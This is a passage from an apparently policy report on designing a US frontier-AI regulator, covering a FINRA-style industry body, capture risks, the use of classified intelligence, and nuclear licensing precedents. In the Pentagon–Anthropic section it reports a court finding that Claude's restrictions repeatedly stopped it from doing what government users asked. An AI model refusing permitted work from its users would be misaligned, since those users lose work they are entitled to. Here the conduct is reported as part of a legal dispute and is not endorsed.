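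Supermajority votes are too slow for emergencies. If a commission took two weeks to find a fourth vote, nearly half of the 32-day run described earlier would be over. Congress could let the chair act alone to stop a run for a few days and require four votes to extend the order.

Fixed criteria and published reasons work best together. If the statute requires the regulator to license any company that meets listed conditions, a company that is denied a license can ask a judge to compare the regulator's published reasons with those conditions. Commissioners appointed later would still have to apply the same criteria.

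Funding the regulator through fees would spare it the annual fight over appropriations, though Sotomayor notes that the White House budget office can still influence an agency's policies. If an outside board's findings bound the regulator, its members would probably hold executive power and the president could dismiss them, but the regulator could ignore findings that were only advisory. A sensible compromise would let the board call its own meetings and publish its opinion, and require the regulator to answer in writing. If the board couldn't call its own meetings, officials could stop convening it, as BIS's leaders have reportedly done with their own committees.

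None of these tools fully protects the staff. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia University law professor quoted in the ABA Journal, thinks the breadth of *Slaughter* could give the president direct control over almost all federal employees, although other precedents protect them. Gorsuch mentions a 2026 rule that makes it easier to dismiss people in tens of thousands more positions. Engineers who can be fired over an unwelcome test result need protection at least as much as commissioners do.

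### A watchdog paid for by the industry

Employing the testers outside the government would also put them beyond the president's control. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. Its member firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it. Lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organization.

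In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) traces the recent interest to his own proposal in April and one that Google published in June. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, followed with a plan on July 14, and Bloomberg reported a Treasury version three days later.

Under Hassabis's plan, a board of independent technical experts would review frontier models, and the industry would pay for their salaries and computing. The body would design tests with government agencies and the national laboratories. At first, developers would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX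 praised the plan. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts it with the federal agency proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which could block releases from the day it began work.

According to the Bloomberg story, which Claims Journal reprinted, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Banks worried about AI-assisted hacking would help set the standards along with the AI companies. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, but the president had not yet seen it. Nobody had explained how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would run, or what the SEC, a financial markets agency, would contribute to overseeing AI.

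Officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) also reported the delay. The White House task force is now responsible for the wider question.

Both plans concentrate on testing models. Thomas's own design is closer to compute oversight, because its staff would audit training and models kept for internal use. Any company with a model trained on 10^26 operations or more would have to join. A newcomer would therefore normally join only after finishing its first run of that size, although the supervisor could designate a company that was trying to evade the rules. Thomas would fund the body by charging companies that sell computing power. Collecting the charge would require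 records of how much each company sells, which would also be useful to a compute regulator.

### How much power a private body can hold

Courts don't let Congress hand government power to a private group without government supervision, a limit known as the private nondelegation doctrine. Thomas concludes that a supervising agency would have to approve the private body's rules before they took effect and hear appeals from its decisions. Some courts also want the supervisor to be able to rewrite the rules. A federal appeals court struck down a private horse-racing authority in 2022 partly because the FTC couldn't change its rules, and Congress soon amended the law.

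Enforcement raises the same problem. In 2024 another appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An order to stop training might harm an AI developer almost as badly as expulsion harms a brokerage, so a private watchdog would probably need a government official's approval before issuing one. The watchdog could still find the danger faster than a government agency, but the government would have to keep the emergency power to halt training.

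Thomas argues that independence would come from the private board, whose members the president couldn't dismiss. The board would provide some independence, but the president can dismiss the supervisor, and the doctrine requires the supervisor to have real control. A president could therefore block a rule he disliked, or have the supervisor write another. He couldn't easily fire the testers or stop them from finding out that a model was dangerous, but this protection would be of little use unless Congress guaranteed their right to publish.

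The private structure might not protect the body from presidential control. If the government chose most of the board and the body existed to carry out a federal law, a court could treat the body as part of the government and its leaders as officers whom the president may remove. Thomas would limit the supervisor to vetoing board candidates, which reduces this risk but gives the industry more influence over who is chosen.

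### The risk of capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. It can happen without bribery, for example if the regulator depends on the industry for information and money, or if its staff hope to work there later.

A FINRA-style body for frontier AI would be unusually vulnerable to pressure from the companies that fund it. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can do much by threatening to withhold its fees. If five AI developers split the cost equally, each would supply a fifth of the budget. Thomas's charge on computing would reduce the developers' influence, though some of them also own data centers that would be subject to the charge.

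Thomas would also give independent members a majority of two or three seats on the board. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. But under his plan, each new independent member would need majority support from the industry members as well as from the sitting independents. With FINRA's numbers, five industry governors could block any candidate they found too strict. Thomas wants this rule so that companies will respect the independent members, but that benefit may not justify giving industry so much power over who is chosen.

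He responds to the worry about industry capture by arguing that competitors want their rivals inspected. That is probably true when a rule hurts one company more than another, but five large developers could still agree on rules that burdened newcomers. He acknowledges this danger for the membership threshold and would let the supervisor set it. In return, he claims, his proposed body could offer higher pay. He estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, roughly five times the top of the standard federal scale, and doubts that Congress would ever let a government agency pay that much.

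The wider objection is that private regulators answer to nobody. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) quotes an earlier Examiner article calling them an "administrative state inside the administrative state", but defends one for AI on the grounds that ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow. Speed is a fair reason to let private experts design tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide who may train a model.

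Industry can capture government commissions. Gorsuch notes that Humphrey owed his FTC seat partly to his party loyalty and perhaps to his close ties to timber companies that the commission had investigated. Removal protection would have kept a commissioner in office regardless of such ties.

### Whether presidential control counts as accountability

Supporters of *Slaughter* think the ruling gives voters back some control. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* describes a product-safety commission that pursued a small Oklahoma company for four years over a claim its own administrative judge rejected. Before it finally dropped the case, the commission erased the judge's ruling so that other companies couldn't cite it. If a president can remove the people responsible, voters can at least blame him when he doesn't. This argument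 deserves weight because a licensing agency could treat a start-up just as badly.

If the president controls a regulator, industry can also influence it through him. In May 2026, President Trump was hours from signing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity when his adviser David Sacks and some technology executives objected, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). He did not sign it, though the main reason was reportedly that he "just hates regulation". Sacks then secured a shorter review period in the June order and kept it voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). As an elected president, Trump was entitled to make that choice. But if a president can dismiss a licensing commission's members, a developer that loses before the commission has good reason to lobby the White House.

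A commission therefore has less of an advantage over a bureau than its advocates assumed. Five of the seven tools in the table would work in an agency with a single head, and only quorums and supermajority votes need several members. A separate commission would still keep the Commerce Secretary, who also promotes American AI exports, out of its decisions. Its members could also publish dissents, though the president could fire them. These advantages may not justify taking several years to build a new agency if independence was the main reason for wanting one.

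Developers would have to plan for more policy changes under either arrangement. The law firm Paul Weiss expects regulated companies to see more shifts in policy as presidents install officials who share their priorities. A data center can take years to build, so a developer might design it under one administration's license conditions and open it under another's.

The accountability argument holds only if voters can see what the president did, and they often can't when a licence decision depends on secret tests and a private call. The Clean Air Act offers a partial remedy. When the Environmental Protection Agency sends certain draft rules to other agencies for review, it must put the drafts and the written comments in the public file. Congress could require an AI regulator to do the same with any White House instruction about a licence or a halted run, withholding only the classified parts.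 The president would keep his authority, and the requirement would barely delay a decision.

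## Defense agencies and the use of classified intelligence

Some facts relevant to a training licence are secret for good reason, and defense and intelligence agencies hold most of them. Unless one of these agencies shares what it knows, a civilian regulator probably won't learn that a foreign developer is about to finish a larger model, or that foreign spies have broken into an applicant's network.

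### What the agencies know

Satellite analysts can watch a foreign data center being built and estimate its size from its power supply. At the earlier ratio of somewhat under 20,000 H100s per 25 megawatts, a 135-megawatt site could hold about 100,000. The images don't show whether the chips have arrived or what they are computing. To learn that, the government depends on the NSA's interception of foreign communications and on people the CIA recruits. These sources can also help trace smuggled chips, whereas a BIS agent who visits a warehouse sees only what is there that day.

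Defense agencies have staff with security clearances and secure buildings, which a new regulator would lack. The Energy and Treasury Departments each have an office in the intelligence community, the group of federal organizations that collect and analyze intelligence. The Commerce Department has traditionally been outside it, which is a slight drawback of the many proposals to put a regulator there.

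Congress could avoid having to share classified intelligence by giving compute oversight to the Pentagon or the NSA. ControlAI rejects this because the law limits how both agencies can deal with Americans. The Pentagon's own purchases of AI may be a bigger obstacle.

### The Pentagon as customer and judge

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout this period.

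In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon staff to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its restrictions on use. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to the military and something it couldn't do without. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

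Each statute sends challenges to a different court, so Anthropic sued twice. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its public criticism. By then the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after the designation and had told the company "we are very close here." A week after the ruling, a senior Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

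The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges held on September 25 that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's support for AI regulation played no part.

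The judges disagreed mainly about whether motive matters. The majority said the definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforces its terms. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling could turn a defense against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

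The two rulings can both stand, because the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California decision under its narrower statute. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

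Even on the majority's account, the Pentagon turned a disagreement over contract terms into a finding of national-security risk. If it had also controlled training licences, Anthropic's next model would have been at stake in the same negotiation. A department that depends on a supplier might also be too lenient, because it has a reason to approve the supplier's next model. The Pentagon's concern about reliability is legitimate, since soldiers may die if software refuses an order at the wrong moment. But a safety regulator will sometimes want a model to refuse more often, which conflicts with a military customer's usual preference for fewer refusals.

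### Twenty-one days at the NSA

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act (U.S. Senate, *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, 2026) would give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center at least 21 days with a frontier model before its release, including access to the weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a department that buys frontier models would also conduct a mandatory check on them.

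The Commerce and Treasury Departments, NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency would each choose at least one member of the NIST board that decides which models the bill covers. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI companies. Every member would need a Top Secret clearance, and anyone denied one would lose their seat. The director of national intelligence would make sure the board received relevant information on cyber threats, in classified briefings if necessary.

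The NSA's tests would lead only to voluntary security guidance. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could also test the model against their own systems before its release. If a company withheld access, the attorney general would give it seven days to withdraw the model from the market and hand it over, after which the daily fines would begin. The fines would apply to each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. Because the bill sets no deadline for that guidance, a company that had broken the rule once might keep paying until the NSA finished its work.

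The bill has no procedure for a company to dispute a test result, and King & Spalding points out that it doesn't explain how companies would take part in a classified review. The engineers who have to fix a flaw might not be allowed to know how the NSA found it. A separate pilot program would share intelligence with companies that serve federal agencies and have staff with security clearances, but only about threats to the supply chain of models the government buys.

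The bill's larger omission for compute oversight is that it would give the NSA no right to examine a training run or a model that a company kept for its own use. The bill also directs the agency to use computing resources provided under Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill tracker, lists no cosponsors for the bill.

A more modest bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly may suit the NSA better. It would have the agency identify weaknesses in advanced AI systems and publish guidance on preventing theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. That would use the agency's knowledge of foreign spies without making it responsible for approving AI systems.

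### What a civilian regulator would need

To read the most sensitive intelligence, a regulator's staff need Top Secret clearances with access to "compartmented" information, meaning material that could expose a source or method. Background checks can take many months, so the regulator would have to start them as soon as it hired people. It would also need rooms built to resist eavesdropping, with separate computers. A few dozen cleared people would probably be enough if some were engineers who could check a compute estimate.

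The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian agency that licenses power reactors, has used intelligence to set security requirements for decades. Its staff hold clearances, and a small group reads intelligence reports and keeps in touch with the FBI and other agencies. The commission uses what they learn to define the attack that a plant's guards must be able to defeat. The public rule describes this attack in general terms, while the plants receive the details under restrictions. An AI regulator could similarly publish a security condition requiring developers to withstand attempted theft by a capable foreign intelligence service, and explain that service's methods only to a developer's cleared security staff.

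The NRC also has a middle category, Safeguards Information, for unclassified details such as the layout of a plant's defenses. People can see it if they need it for their work and pass a background check. Most of a data center's security plan would fit in a category like this, so the regulator would not have to classify it.

An agency can mark an intelligence report "originator controlled", which bars anyone from passing it on or using it in a new document without that agency's consent. A regulator could therefore read such a report but not cite it in a decision until the agency agreed. If consent took a month, a 32-day training run would be nearly over. The usual solution is a tear line, a line on the page below which the agency writes a less revealing version that readers may share. Congress could require a tear line in any report the regulator relied on and have the director of national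 intelligence settle disputes within days.

CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, is an example of fixed contact between a regulator and the intelligence agencies. The 2024 Senate framework held by AGORA suggested CFIUS as a model for the whole regulator, but the committee's use of intelligence may be the more useful part to copy. When the committee accepts a case, the director of national intelligence has 30 days to deliver an analysis of the threat, drawing on all the intelligence agencies. The director has no vote, and the statute limits the role to analysis. The Treasury, which chairs the committee, and the other voting members then decide how to respond.

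This division would suit an AI regulator. It would also reduce the Pentagon's conflict of interest, because defense analysts could describe a foreign program without deciding an American company's application. They might still exaggerate foreign progress if their department wanted faster development at home, so the regulator should see how confident they are and where other agencies disagree. CFIUS mostly needs intelligence about foreigners, which the agencies exist to collect. An AI regulator should also ask them for foreign intelligence, and use its own inspectors to learn about American developers.

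### A licence decision with a secret in it

Suppose an American developer applies to train a model with 10^27 operations on 400,000 B200s, which would take about 32 days. The regulator wants a two-week pause in the middle for safety tests. Intelligence agencies then report that a foreign lab has been training for 200 days on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and is nearing the same total, and that the lab's government has tried to steal American models.

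At 40 percent utilization, the foreign run would take 289 days and has 89 left. The American run would take 46 days including the stop and would finish first if it started promptly, so the report is no reason to drop the tests. If the developer needed another two months to prepare, it would finish after 106 days, 17 days behind the foreign lab. But if the foreign lab reached only 30 percent utilization, its run would take about 386 days, with 186 left, and the American developer would finish well ahead even with the two-month delay. An official who knew only that a rival was "close" might drop the tests unnecessarily.

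The regulator decides to keep the stop and require stronger protection for the weights before training starts. This will cost money, so the developer will want to know why. The number of foreign chips may be safe to disclose, because private companies also sell satellite pictures. The start date and the utilization rate are much riskier to disclose, because perhaps only a few dozen people at the lab know them. A range such as "within about six months" could have come from many sources.

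| Who | What they could learn |
|---|---|
| The public | The decision, its conditions, and that officials used classified evidence about foreign developers |
| The applicant | All the unclassified evidence, and a summary: a foreign developer may finish a comparable run within about six months, and theft is a serious risk |
| The applicant's cleared lawyer or engineer | The estimate and its uncertainty, if the originating agency agrees |
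| A judge | The full report, in private |

The legal minimum for disclosing evidence to a company comes from a case about wind farms. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several wind-farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training area, and President Obama ordered it to sell them on national-security grounds. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that judges could hear a constitutional claim about the procedure. According to Squire Patton Boggs (2014), Ralls should have received notice of the action, access to the evidence and a chance to rebut it. Ralls had met officials and submitted documents, but this was not enough because it "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to their concerns. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, wrote after the ruling that the government typically gave companies none of the information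 behind such decisions.

The right of access covers only unclassified evidence. Midpage's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* traces this to earlier cases about groups that the State Department had listed as terrorist organizations. The imaginary developer would therefore get the summary and could answer the part about itself, perhaps by showing that its security was already good enough, but it could not test the claim about the foreign lab.

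*Ralls* might not protect a licence applicant. Ralls already owned the wind farms, and JD Supra observes that most buyers file with CFIUS before they complete a purchase, when they have no such property to lose. An applicant owns its chips but has no licence yet. Its claim would be stronger if the statute required the regulator to license any company that met fixed criteria, because courts often treat a benefit as property when officials have little discretion to refuse it. Congress could remove the doubt by writing the three *Ralls* protections into the licensing law.

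When a judge reviews secret evidence without the other side present, the judge hears only the government's explanation of it. The court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance can appoint outsiders with security clearances to argue against the government, and a licensing law could allow the same. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing hearing rules add two protections. Anyone who introduces classified evidence must give the other parties an unclassified statement of it that is as accurate and complete as possible, and the presiding officer must take into account that those parties had no chance to rebut the classified version.

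### Keeping secrecy to foreign facts

Secrecy has begun to affect decisions about American models. A classified test determines which models the June executive order covers, and days after the president signed it, Anthropic had to withdraw two models because of evidence it had heard described but had not seen. Officials who can classify one part of a decision may find it convenient to classify the rest.

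A regulator without access to classified intelligence could do more lasting damage. It might approve a security plan that foreign spies had already defeated, and nobody can recall a stolen model. It might also impose a long delay because it wrongly assumed that no foreign lab was close, though it could correct that error by lifting the delay.

The regulator should therefore have access to the intelligence, but only for limited uses. It could use classified evidence about foreign labs and spies to decide when a training run may start and how well the developer must protect it. A finding that the applicant's own model is dangerous should rest on evidence that the applicant can see. Some tests for nuclear or biological weapons would need an exception because the correct answers are classified, but the developer's cleared staff could still examine the results. Congress could ask for a yearly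 count of decisions that relied on secret evidence, to see whether the exception was becoming routine.

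## Nuclear licensing as a precedent for split authority

If BIS kept control of chip exports and a new regulator licensed domestic training runs, AI companies would answer to two agencies for closely related activities. American nuclear companies have long dealt with four agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses domestic reactors and exports of reactors and fuel. The Energy Department controls transfers of know-how, BIS controls equipment that also has non-nuclear uses, and the State Department negotiates the agreements that the exports depend on.

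### How Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a single Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made nuclear weapons, developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Governing Legislation* explains. During the 1960s, critics complained that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak, according to the NRC's history. Then tests in Idaho raised doubts about whether emergency water would reach an overheating reactor core. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts challenged its safety rules.

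By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. Besides safety, Congress wanted an agency for energy research of every kind after the 1973 oil embargo. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. According to Wellock and Boyle (2025), in *Atomic Fission*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and most of the Atomic Energy Commission's other work went to a research administration that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

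The NRC opened on January 19, 1975, 100 days after Ford signed the act, because it inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. Congress couldn't use the same method to create an AI regulator that quickly, because no existing agency has staff who license AI training.

### Whether the separation made reactors safer

In a blog post, the NRC (2014) credited the split that created it with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry." After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, however, a presidential commission found that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional outlook. The commission proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. President Carter kept the commissioners but gave the chair more power in emergencies.

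In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection by several weeks. When workers did the inspection, they found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part out of concern for the owner's costs.

No American power reactor has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979. But after that accident the industry also set up its own inspection body and improved its training, so it is hard to say how much a separate regulator contributed. Japan offers more direct evidence. Until 2012 its nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the 2011 Fukushima accident partly on collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, and Japan moved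 regulation to a new commission.

Separating regulation from promotion seems to remove one cause of weak regulation but leave others, such as regulators' sympathy for the industry's costs. Removing that one cause is still a reason not to leave compute oversight with a commerce secretary who also promotes American AI exports.

### One reactor sale

Before an American company can sell a reactor to a foreign utility, the buyer's government must have a "123 agreement" on peaceful nuclear cooperation with the United States, named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The State Department negotiates these agreements, which take about 400 days on average, according to *Nuclear Reactor Exports 101*, a guide from the think tank Third Way. The United States has 25 of them, which already cover many buyers.

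To bid for the contract, the company has to describe its design in detail. The Department of Energy controls such transfers of nuclear technology under part 810 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires no advance approval for most transfers to 51 destinations, the latest addition being Thailand (Department of Energy, 2026). For other destinations, the company applies to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a separately organized agency within the department.

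GAO's *Nuclear Commerce* (2014) describes three stages of review. Department of Energy staff first analyze the application. They then send it to State, which has to agree, and to Commerce, Defense and the NRC, which only have to be consulted. Finally, they make a recommendation to the Secretary of Energy, who can't delegate the decision. GAO examined all 89 authorizations granted from 2008 through 2013 and found median times of 71, 105 and 125 days for the three stages.

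A company needs an NRC licence under part 110 to export a reactor and its fuel. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 set the procedure. The NRC can't issue the licence until the Secretary of State reports the executive branch's judgment that the export will not be "inimical to the common defense and security", according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2155*. The executive branch has 60 days to reach that judgment, unless the Secretary of State allows more. If the NRC then takes longer than 60 days, it must tell the applicant why. After another 60 days, the president may authorize the export himself, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2155*, but must wait longer if the NRC has opened public proceedings or raised new concerns.

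BIS licenses the turbines, generators, pipes and valves. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, it also licenses process control systems and simulators.

| Part of the sale | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the buyer's government | State negotiates it | About 400 days on average, once per country |
| Design details and technical help | Secretary of Energy, if State agrees | Medians of 71, 105 and 125 days for the three stages, 2008–2013 |
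| Reactor and fuel | NRC, after State reports the executive branch's judgment | Up to 60 days for the judgment; the president may step in 120 days later |
| Turbines, generators and simulators | BIS, after other departments review the application | 62 days on average in 2025, for licences of all kinds |

If a 123 agreement were already in place, a company that took the other steps one after another would wait about 543 days, or 18 months. This total is only illustrative, because medians don't add up exactly, the figures come from different years, and a company can apply for some licences at the same time.

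State and Defense would review this sale three times, once for each licensing agency. The Energy Department would decide one application and review the other two. The standards also overlap. GAO's *DOE's Control Over Nuclear Technology Exports* (1986) found that Energy weighed six factors, four of which resembled the NRC's standards. An exporter therefore has to explain the same buyer and purpose more than once.

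### Delay and confusion

The Energy Department aimed to finish each of the first two stages in 30 days. It missed that target in 80 of the 89 cases for the first stage and in 85 for the second. It denied no applications in those six years, so the system restrained exports mainly through conditions and delays. One exporter told GAO that Chinese clients had advised it not to bid if it would need an authorization. An Indian engineer at an American plant needed one to do the whole job, and left before it arrived 14 months later.

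Exporters also struggled to learn what the rule covered. Its definition of a nuclear reactor was broad enough to include thousands of ordinary components, and it never mentioned marketing, although sales pitches often include technical details. Energy Department officials answered questions case by case and didn't record every answer. A university's export officer said one definition seemed "made up on the spot." Another exporter saw an incentive not to ask, because a company that went ahead could later argue that nothing in the rule forbade it. The NRC, by contrast, publishes an illustrative list of the reactor parts it controls.

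Enforcement was weak too. Energy Department officials closely analyzed fewer than 10 percent of the reports that exporters filed, and the department had never taken formal action over a violation. It hadn't worked out whether it had the power to impose civil fines, a question Congress settled in 2018.

Industry figures suggest that the delays had grown. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports* reports that authorizations took an average of 130 days in the 1990s and almost 400 later. Its *Export Control Reform* puts the equivalent approval in other leading supplier countries at five weeks to three months. The institute lobbies for exporters, but GAO's medians are broadly consistent with its complaint. It is harder to show that American companies lost many sales because of the delays, since some of their foreign competitors were state-owned or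 subsidized.

The Department of Energy updated part 810 in 2015, its first full revision since 1986. In its *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology Report* (2020), the department told Congress that processing times had fallen over four years. But the law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out in *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2019* (2020) that a larger share of applications for foreign employees in the United States could explain part of the fall. GAO's figures support that possibility. The middle stage took a median of 46 days for the employee applications and 126 for the others, mainly because the others needed written assurances from a foreign government.

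In May 2025, President Trump's order *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025) gave the Department of Energy 30 days to decide each export request. The 30 days begin only when the application and the department's own analysis are complete, and they exclude time spent waiting for the State Department's agreement or foreign assurances. The State Department was the slowest reviewer in GAO's study, with a median of 86 days. The Energy Department could therefore meet every deadline while exporters still waited for months.

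### When the agencies disagree

In August 2010, the Defense Department would agree to one application only if the Energy Department restricted what the foreign workers could see. Energy held the application for ten months while Defense reconsidered. Defense dropped its conditions after reviewing the workers' backgrounds and Energy's analysis. The review took 824 days in total. Energy only had to consult Defense, so the energy secretary could have decided without Defense's agreement, but this did little to help the applicant because the secretary's staff preferred to wait.

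The Department of Energy cannot proceed until the State Department agrees. In April 2009, Energy asked for views on exporting a computer program to a Chinese university and requested replies within 30 days. State agreed in January 2011, two weeks after the Chinese government supplied its assurance.

The 1978 act has a clearer way to resolve disputes over reactors and fuel. In 1980 the NRC voted unanimously against sending uranium fuel to India, which would not accept international inspection of all its nuclear plants. President Carter overruled the commission by executive order. The House voted to stop him, but the Senate let the export go ahead by a two-vote margin. Everyone could see who had made the decision and why the NRC had objected.

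### The commission since 2025

NRC commissioners serve fixed terms, the number from any one party is limited, and industry fees cover nearly all of the agency's budget. These are most of the protections considered earlier for an AI commission. They did not stop President Trump from dismissing one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, a year before the Supreme Court's ruling on removal protection.

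A month earlier, Executive Order 14300 had required the commission to propose a complete revision of its rules within nine months and finish it within 18. In March 2026 the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 rules, including a revision of the export rules in part 110. Every rule at the proposal stage had a publication date after the nine-month deadline. The largest is 553 pages long, and Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thinks it may be the most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation.

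According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the president's order told the commission to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress took the job of promoting nuclear power away from the regulator in 1974, and the order has partly restored it. Congress shares responsibility for the change, because it had asked for faster licensing in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, reports that the commission's chair, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy in June but said that soaring demand for power requires regulators to act more quickly.

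Three rules that the commission announced this autumn show what this means in practice:

- Vendors can use test data from Energy and Defense demonstration reactors when they apply for a commercial licence. The NRC proposed this on April 2 and announced the final rule on October 22, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
- Hearings on disputed applications should take about a year, or six months in the simplest cases, where they often used to take several years. They will begin while the staff are still reviewing the application, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
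- The independent committee of reactor safety experts will concentrate on novel designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

The rule on test data took effect about eight months after it was proposed, slightly sooner than the nine months assumed earlier for notice and comment. A civilian commission can evidently make rules fairly quickly when the White House presses it to.

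Starting hearings earlier needn't make reactors less safe, because applicants still have to meet the same standards. The commission's cuts to inspection are harder to justify, because they will save operators money but won't shorten the review of any new reactor. Morgan Lewis puts the cuts at about 38 percent of the resources for safety inspections and 50 percent of those for security inspections.

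Some reactors can also start outside the NRC's system. The NRC regulates commercial reactors, while the Departments of Energy and Defense can regulate demonstration projects and defense facilities, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026). The May 2025 export order also directed the Department of Energy to approve privately funded reactors on its land to power AI data centers, with the goal of running the first by November 2027. The department that promotes nuclear power is again deciding whether some private reactors are safe enough to run. An AI law with a similar exception for projects on government land could let a developer avoid the licensing agency by moving its largest training run there.

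### Where chips differ from reactors

The Energy Department granted about 15 authorizations a year in the period GAO studied. Chip companies sell millions of AI chips, so BIS couldn't give each one the attention a reactor gets.

Delays also matter more for chips than for reactors. The NRC's initial license for a power reactor lasts 40 years, so a one-year delay equals 2.5 percent of that period. If a chip is useful for five years, the same delay equals 20 percent of its useful life. The median times for the three stages at Energy add up to 301 days, long enough for the largest cluster described earlier to complete nine runs of 10^27 operations.

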